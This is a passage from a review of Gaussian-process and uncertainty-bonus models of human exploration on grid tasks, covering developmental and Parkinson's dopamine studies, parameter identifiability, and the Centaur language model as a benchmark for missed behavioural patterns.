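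Griffiths and colleagues answered that critics should distinguish a model, which makes specific assumptions and can fail, from a framework, which is a set of tools for building models. Researchers judge a framework by whether it leads to new predictions that experiments confirm. Griffiths and colleagues added that neural networks and rule-based models have just as many adjustable parts, and that a Bayesian researcher at least has to state the assumptions openly. They also listed several papers that do compare Bayesian models with rivals.

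The complaint about missing rival models applies to Sexton and Ren, who didn't test whether a simple habit could explain the ecoRacer runs, but not to Wu and colleagues, who included local search and win-stay lose-sample. The complaint about flexible priors is harder to dismiss. Researchers usually model search with a smooth kernel and a constant prior mean, even though function-learning experiments support priors with more structure. If the prior represents what people expect of unknown functions, it should not change just because the task does. Wu and colleagues also had to add a preference for nearby tiles, which can't be derived from the task because every tile is equally easy to click.

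In a rejoinder, Bowers and Davis (2012) argued that researchers in practice treat a successful Bayesian model as evidence that people are close to optimal. Search researchers have sometimes come close to doing this. If the fitted ℓ had matched the true one, they could have concluded that people learn the structure of their environment. It was too short, and Wu and colleagues used simulations to show that a short ℓ can work as well or better. This was a real test, because the simulations could have shown that a short ℓ does badly. But if both a match and a mismatch can be taken as signs that people are close to optimal, either result gives that claim only modest support.

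### What the model rules out

In *How persuasive is a good fit*, Roberts and Pashler criticise the use of good fits as evidence for theories with free parameters. A good fit doesn't show which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, or how likely they were. Roberts and Pashler recommend working out what the theory forbids, then checking whether plausible results would have contradicted it.

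Cross-validation addresses only part of this criticism. It shows that a model hasn't merely fitted noise, but a model can predict left-out rounds well because the test was easy to pass. In Wu and colleagues' second experiment, a model that ignored rewards and mostly opened new tiles near the last click achieved most of the winning model's score without using a GP.

With a softmax choice rule, the GP-UCB model gives every choice some probability, so no single click can refute it. Its predictions about confidence are stricter, because uncertainty under a fixed kernel doesn't depend on the outcomes observed.

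This suggests an experiment of the kind Roberts and Pashler recommend. A researcher could open the same tiles for two groups, show one group a smooth pattern of rewards and the other an erratic one, and ask both how confident they are about an unopened tile. The fixed-kernel model predicts equal confidence. People who saw the erratic rewards would quite likely be less sure, and no value of β or τ could explain the difference. The model would need an ℓ that changes with the results.

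### Parameters that change with age

A single fit may be weak evidence, but the parameters would be more convincing if they differed between people in sensible ways. In *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization*, Giron, Ciranka and colleagues (2023) tested this with 281 people aged 5 to 55, combining two earlier experiments, with 52 and 79 participants, and new data from 150 others, mostly adolescents. Everyone searched 8 × 8 grids to collect as many points as possible, with 25 clicks per round.

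Older participants earned more (a correlation of 0.51 between age and reward) and opened fewer different tiles. Although everyone knew that repeating was allowed, children of five and six repeated a tile about as often as they would have by clicking at random. They didn't make up for this by finding better tiles, so they were exploring too much.

Giron and colleagues fitted the GP and UCB model to each person, then modelled how each parameter changed with age, allowing the slope to change once. The slopes are on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts them to percentages.

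| Parameter | Change per year in childhood | Age at which the slope changed | 95% interval for that age |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ | +8% | 12.7 | 7.7 to 19.8 |
| β | −32% | 9.1 | 7.4 to 11.4 |
| τ | −45% | 7.7 | 6.9 to 8.8 |

The estimates of the yearly changes are rough. The interval for β, for example, runs from a 12 per cent fall to a 55 per cent fall. After the change in slope, none of the parameters changed reliably with age. According to the model, children become less random as they grow up, but they also generalise more widely and become less attracted to uncertain tiles.

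To check that the model needs all its parts, Giron and colleagues removed or replaced one at a time:

- They replaced the GP with a model that learns about each tile separately.
- They set β to zero, which removes the uncertainty bonus.
- They replaced softmax with a rule that usually picks the highest-scoring tile and otherwise picks any tile at random.

The full model predicted choices best in every age group, though the evidence was ambiguous for the five- and six-year-olds. In simulations, the version without the uncertainty bonus produced learning curves similar to those of most age groups, but only the full model reproduced the curves of children under nine, whose average rewards fell towards the end of a round.

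Giron and colleagues also asked whether development leads to good parameter values. They simulated 100 rounds for each of a million combinations of ℓ, β and τ, then started standard optimisation algorithms from the youngest children's values. None of the algorithms found combinations with reliably higher rewards than those of adults. Adults had a lower ℓ and β than the best algorithm, and Giron and colleagues suggest that narrow generalisation may save mental effort.

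That explanation requires a process other than the exact GP, because the exact GP's matrix is the same size for every ℓ. A short ℓ saves effort only if the person ignores distant results. With ℓ = 1, results more than three tiles away have correlations of about 0.01 or less, so ignoring them would do little harm. With ℓ = 4, the true value in this experiment, even opposite corners of the grid have a correlation of 0.05, and most results matter.

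The results also call for caution because the study compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they developed, and because the model predicted young children's choices less well than adults'. As Giron and colleagues acknowledge, if a child uses a strategy that the model doesn't include, fitting the model will still produce values of ℓ, β and τ, and these may look like poor settings of the adult strategy.

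### Parameters and dopamine

Meder and colleagues could say more about causes in their Parkinson's study because they randomly assigned patients to do the task either shortly after taking levodopa, which replenishes dopamine, or shortly before their next dose. The table compares patients off medication with the other two groups. For ℓ and β, it gives the chance that two randomly chosen people, one from each group being compared, would differ in the stated direction. These chances are calculated from the published test statistics, and 50 per cent would mean no difference.

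| Comparison group | Lower average reward off medication | Higher β off medication | Smaller ℓ off medication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients on medication | 1.4 standard deviations | 77% | Inconclusive |
| Controls | 1.8 standard deviations | 81% | 70% |

These effects are large, especially for reward, and they also appear without fitting a model. Patients on medication repeated a tile on 16 per cent of clicks, compared with 3 per cent off medication. Controls and medicated patients stayed close to the previous tile after a high reward and moved further away after a low one, but patients off medication hardly adjusted their distance.

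The design has some weaknesses. Meder and colleagues tested each patient only once, either on or off medication. The controls had nerve damage outside the brain, so the comparison doesn't show whether levodopa restores the performance of healthy people. Patients in the unmedicated group had taken their last dose about four hours earlier, a shorter gap than the overnight break in many other studies. This probably made the difference between the two patient groups smaller, which makes its size more impressive.

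It is less clear what the higher β means. In the model, β is the weight on uncertainty relative to the weight on reward, so it can rise because uncertainty matters more or because reward matters less. Suppose that a patient responds to only a fraction g of each reward. With a prior mean of zero, the predicted rewards shrink by the same factor, and the score that enters the softmax rule becomes

(g m(x) + β s(x)) / τ = (m(x) + (β/g) s(x)) / (τ/g)

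A patient who responds half as strongly to rewards therefore looks exactly like one whose β and τ have both doubled. Meder and colleagues suggest that low dopamine may make known rewards less salient. The average τ didn't differ between groups, which counts against this being the whole explanation, but the estimates of τ varied so much in patients off medication that it remains possible for some of them.

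### Would the results survive a different surrogate?

Both studies fixed the prior mean at zero for everyone, so neither could detect differences in optimism. With ℓ = 1, β = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the four-position searcher from earlier, who has seen a result of 1 at position 0, repeats that position with probability 0.48. Raising β to 1.5 lowers this to less than 0.001. Keeping β at 0.5 but raising the prior mean to 1 lowers it to 0.003, because the searcher now expects an average untried position to be as good as the one already found. Fitting the model could therefore give a high β to a young child who believes there must be something better elsewhere but is not attracted to uncertainty.

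A preference for nearby tiles could also change the estimates. Five- and six-year-olds and Parkinson's patients off medication both tended to open a tile beside their last one and seldom repeated a tile. A simple habit of moving to the next new tile could produce this pattern. The comparison models in the two studies had no such preference, although adding one greatly improved the GP and UCB model on Wu and colleagues' grids. Trouble with moving the mouse could explain why some patients stayed close to the last tile, but not why they avoided repeating it, since an immediate repeat needs no movement.

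The behavioural findings would be the same under any surrogate. With age, people repeat good tiles more often, and how far they move depends more strongly on the last reward. Both effects are weak in patients off medication. The claim that children's generalisation widens until about age 13 depends much more on the GP, because a habit of staying after a win and moving after a loss would also make the distance moved depend on the last reward.

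Meder and colleagues cite an experiment, analysed with a different kind of model, in which levodopa reduced directed exploration in healthy volunteers but left random exploration unchanged. The options had independent rewards that changed over time, so the result did not depend on a spatial kernel. Agreement across different tasks and models supports a link between dopamine and β better than another good fit on a grid would. The experiment provides no evidence about the difference in ℓ, which has no counterpart in a task without generalisation.

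### How much predictable behaviour the model misses

Even if the parameters track real differences between people, the model may leave out much of what people do. Researchers can look for patterns it misses by training a flexible model on human choices and comparing the two models' predictions. In all but one of Binz and colleagues' comparisons, the language model Centaur predicted responses better than specialised cognitive models. Its average log loss was 0.44 per response, compared with 0.56 for the cognitive models.

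The gap is much larger for the grid task, at 0.93 in Oh and Gobet's figures, so Centaur assigns a typical click about two and a half times the probability that the cognitive model does. This is partly because the grid has 30 tiles to choose from, which leaves more room for improvement than a choice between two options.

Some of the gap comes from giving everyone the same parameters in the cognitive model. The gap would be more than a third smaller with Wu and colleagues' individual fits, although the two tests left out different data.

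Centaur also uses each participant's earlier choices, which seems to matter a great deal. Binz and colleagues estimated a noise ceiling, the best score any model should reach given how variable people are, for two experiments where each response could be treated as a separate problem. Centaur exceeded this ceiling because it used patterns across responses that the estimate ignored. When it had to predict each response without the others, it did only about as well as the specialised models. Neither experiment involved search, and the ceiling can't be estimated this way when each choice depends on earlier results, so nobody has a comparable ceiling for the grid task.

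A large gap shows that the GP model misses something predictable, but what it misses may be unimportant. Suppose that someone searching a row of tiles follows the GP and UCB model perfectly, except that they always go right when the tiles on both sides have equal scores. The GP model gives each side a probability of at most one half, while a flexible model that has learned the habit gives the right-hand tile a probability close to 1. The difference in log loss is ln 2, or 0.69, for each such choice. With four equal neighbours on a grid, it would be ln 4, or 1.39. The gap could therefore be as large as Centaur's even though the GP model is entirely right about this person's beliefs and exploration weight.

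A small gap would not prove the GP model right, either. The flexible model might have missed the same pattern as the GP model, or the person might use a method that takes little computation and leads to nearly the same choices. Griffiths and colleagues expect a correct account of the mental process to fit better than a correct account of the problem, because only the account of the process can predict the errors the process causes.

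Critics of Centaur doubt that we can learn much about the mind from its predictions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, because the model proposes no mental mechanisms and the same method could model data that have nothing to do with human thought. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur predicted people's responses in economic games with 64 per cent accuracy, but an artificial agent's with only 35 per cent. This shows that the trained model is specific to people, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the same method could be used to train another copy on the agent's responses.

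*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that researchers who judge only by outputs can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. The GP model faces the same problem, because researchers also fit it to people's choices. Its advantage is that we can see why it predicts each choice and test its parts separately, for instance by asking people how confident they are. Wu and colleagues also showed that simulated GP searchers learn the grid task at roughly the rate people do. Binz and colleagues let Centaur generate its own choices in three other tasks, but apparently not in the grid task.

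Flexible models may be most useful for showing where a simpler model goes wrong. Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment where people chose between two products using four expert ratings. They asked a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe people's strategy. In its description, people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Written as a formula, this strategy predicted choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but its AIC (a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters) was 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur.

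Binz and colleagues then looked at the ten responses where Centaur's advantage was greatest. In each, the person had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but a better rating from a more reliable expert. The researchers replaced the strict tie-breaking rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, and the AIC fell to 71.7. The new model is as accurate as Centaur and much easier to understand. However, they revised it after seeing the responses it had to explain, so it still needs to be tested on new people. The symbolic functions for the value of information have already passed a harder test, on a different task.

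Researchers could use the same method on the grid task by listing the clicks that Centaur predicts much better than an individually fitted GP and UCB model. If most of these clicks are moves in a favourite direction, adding a small bias term would remove the difference without changing the account of generalisation. If most come after surprising rewards, the fixed kernel is more likely the cause. If they are early clicks on the same few tiles in every round, the person has probably carried over a routine from earlier grids.
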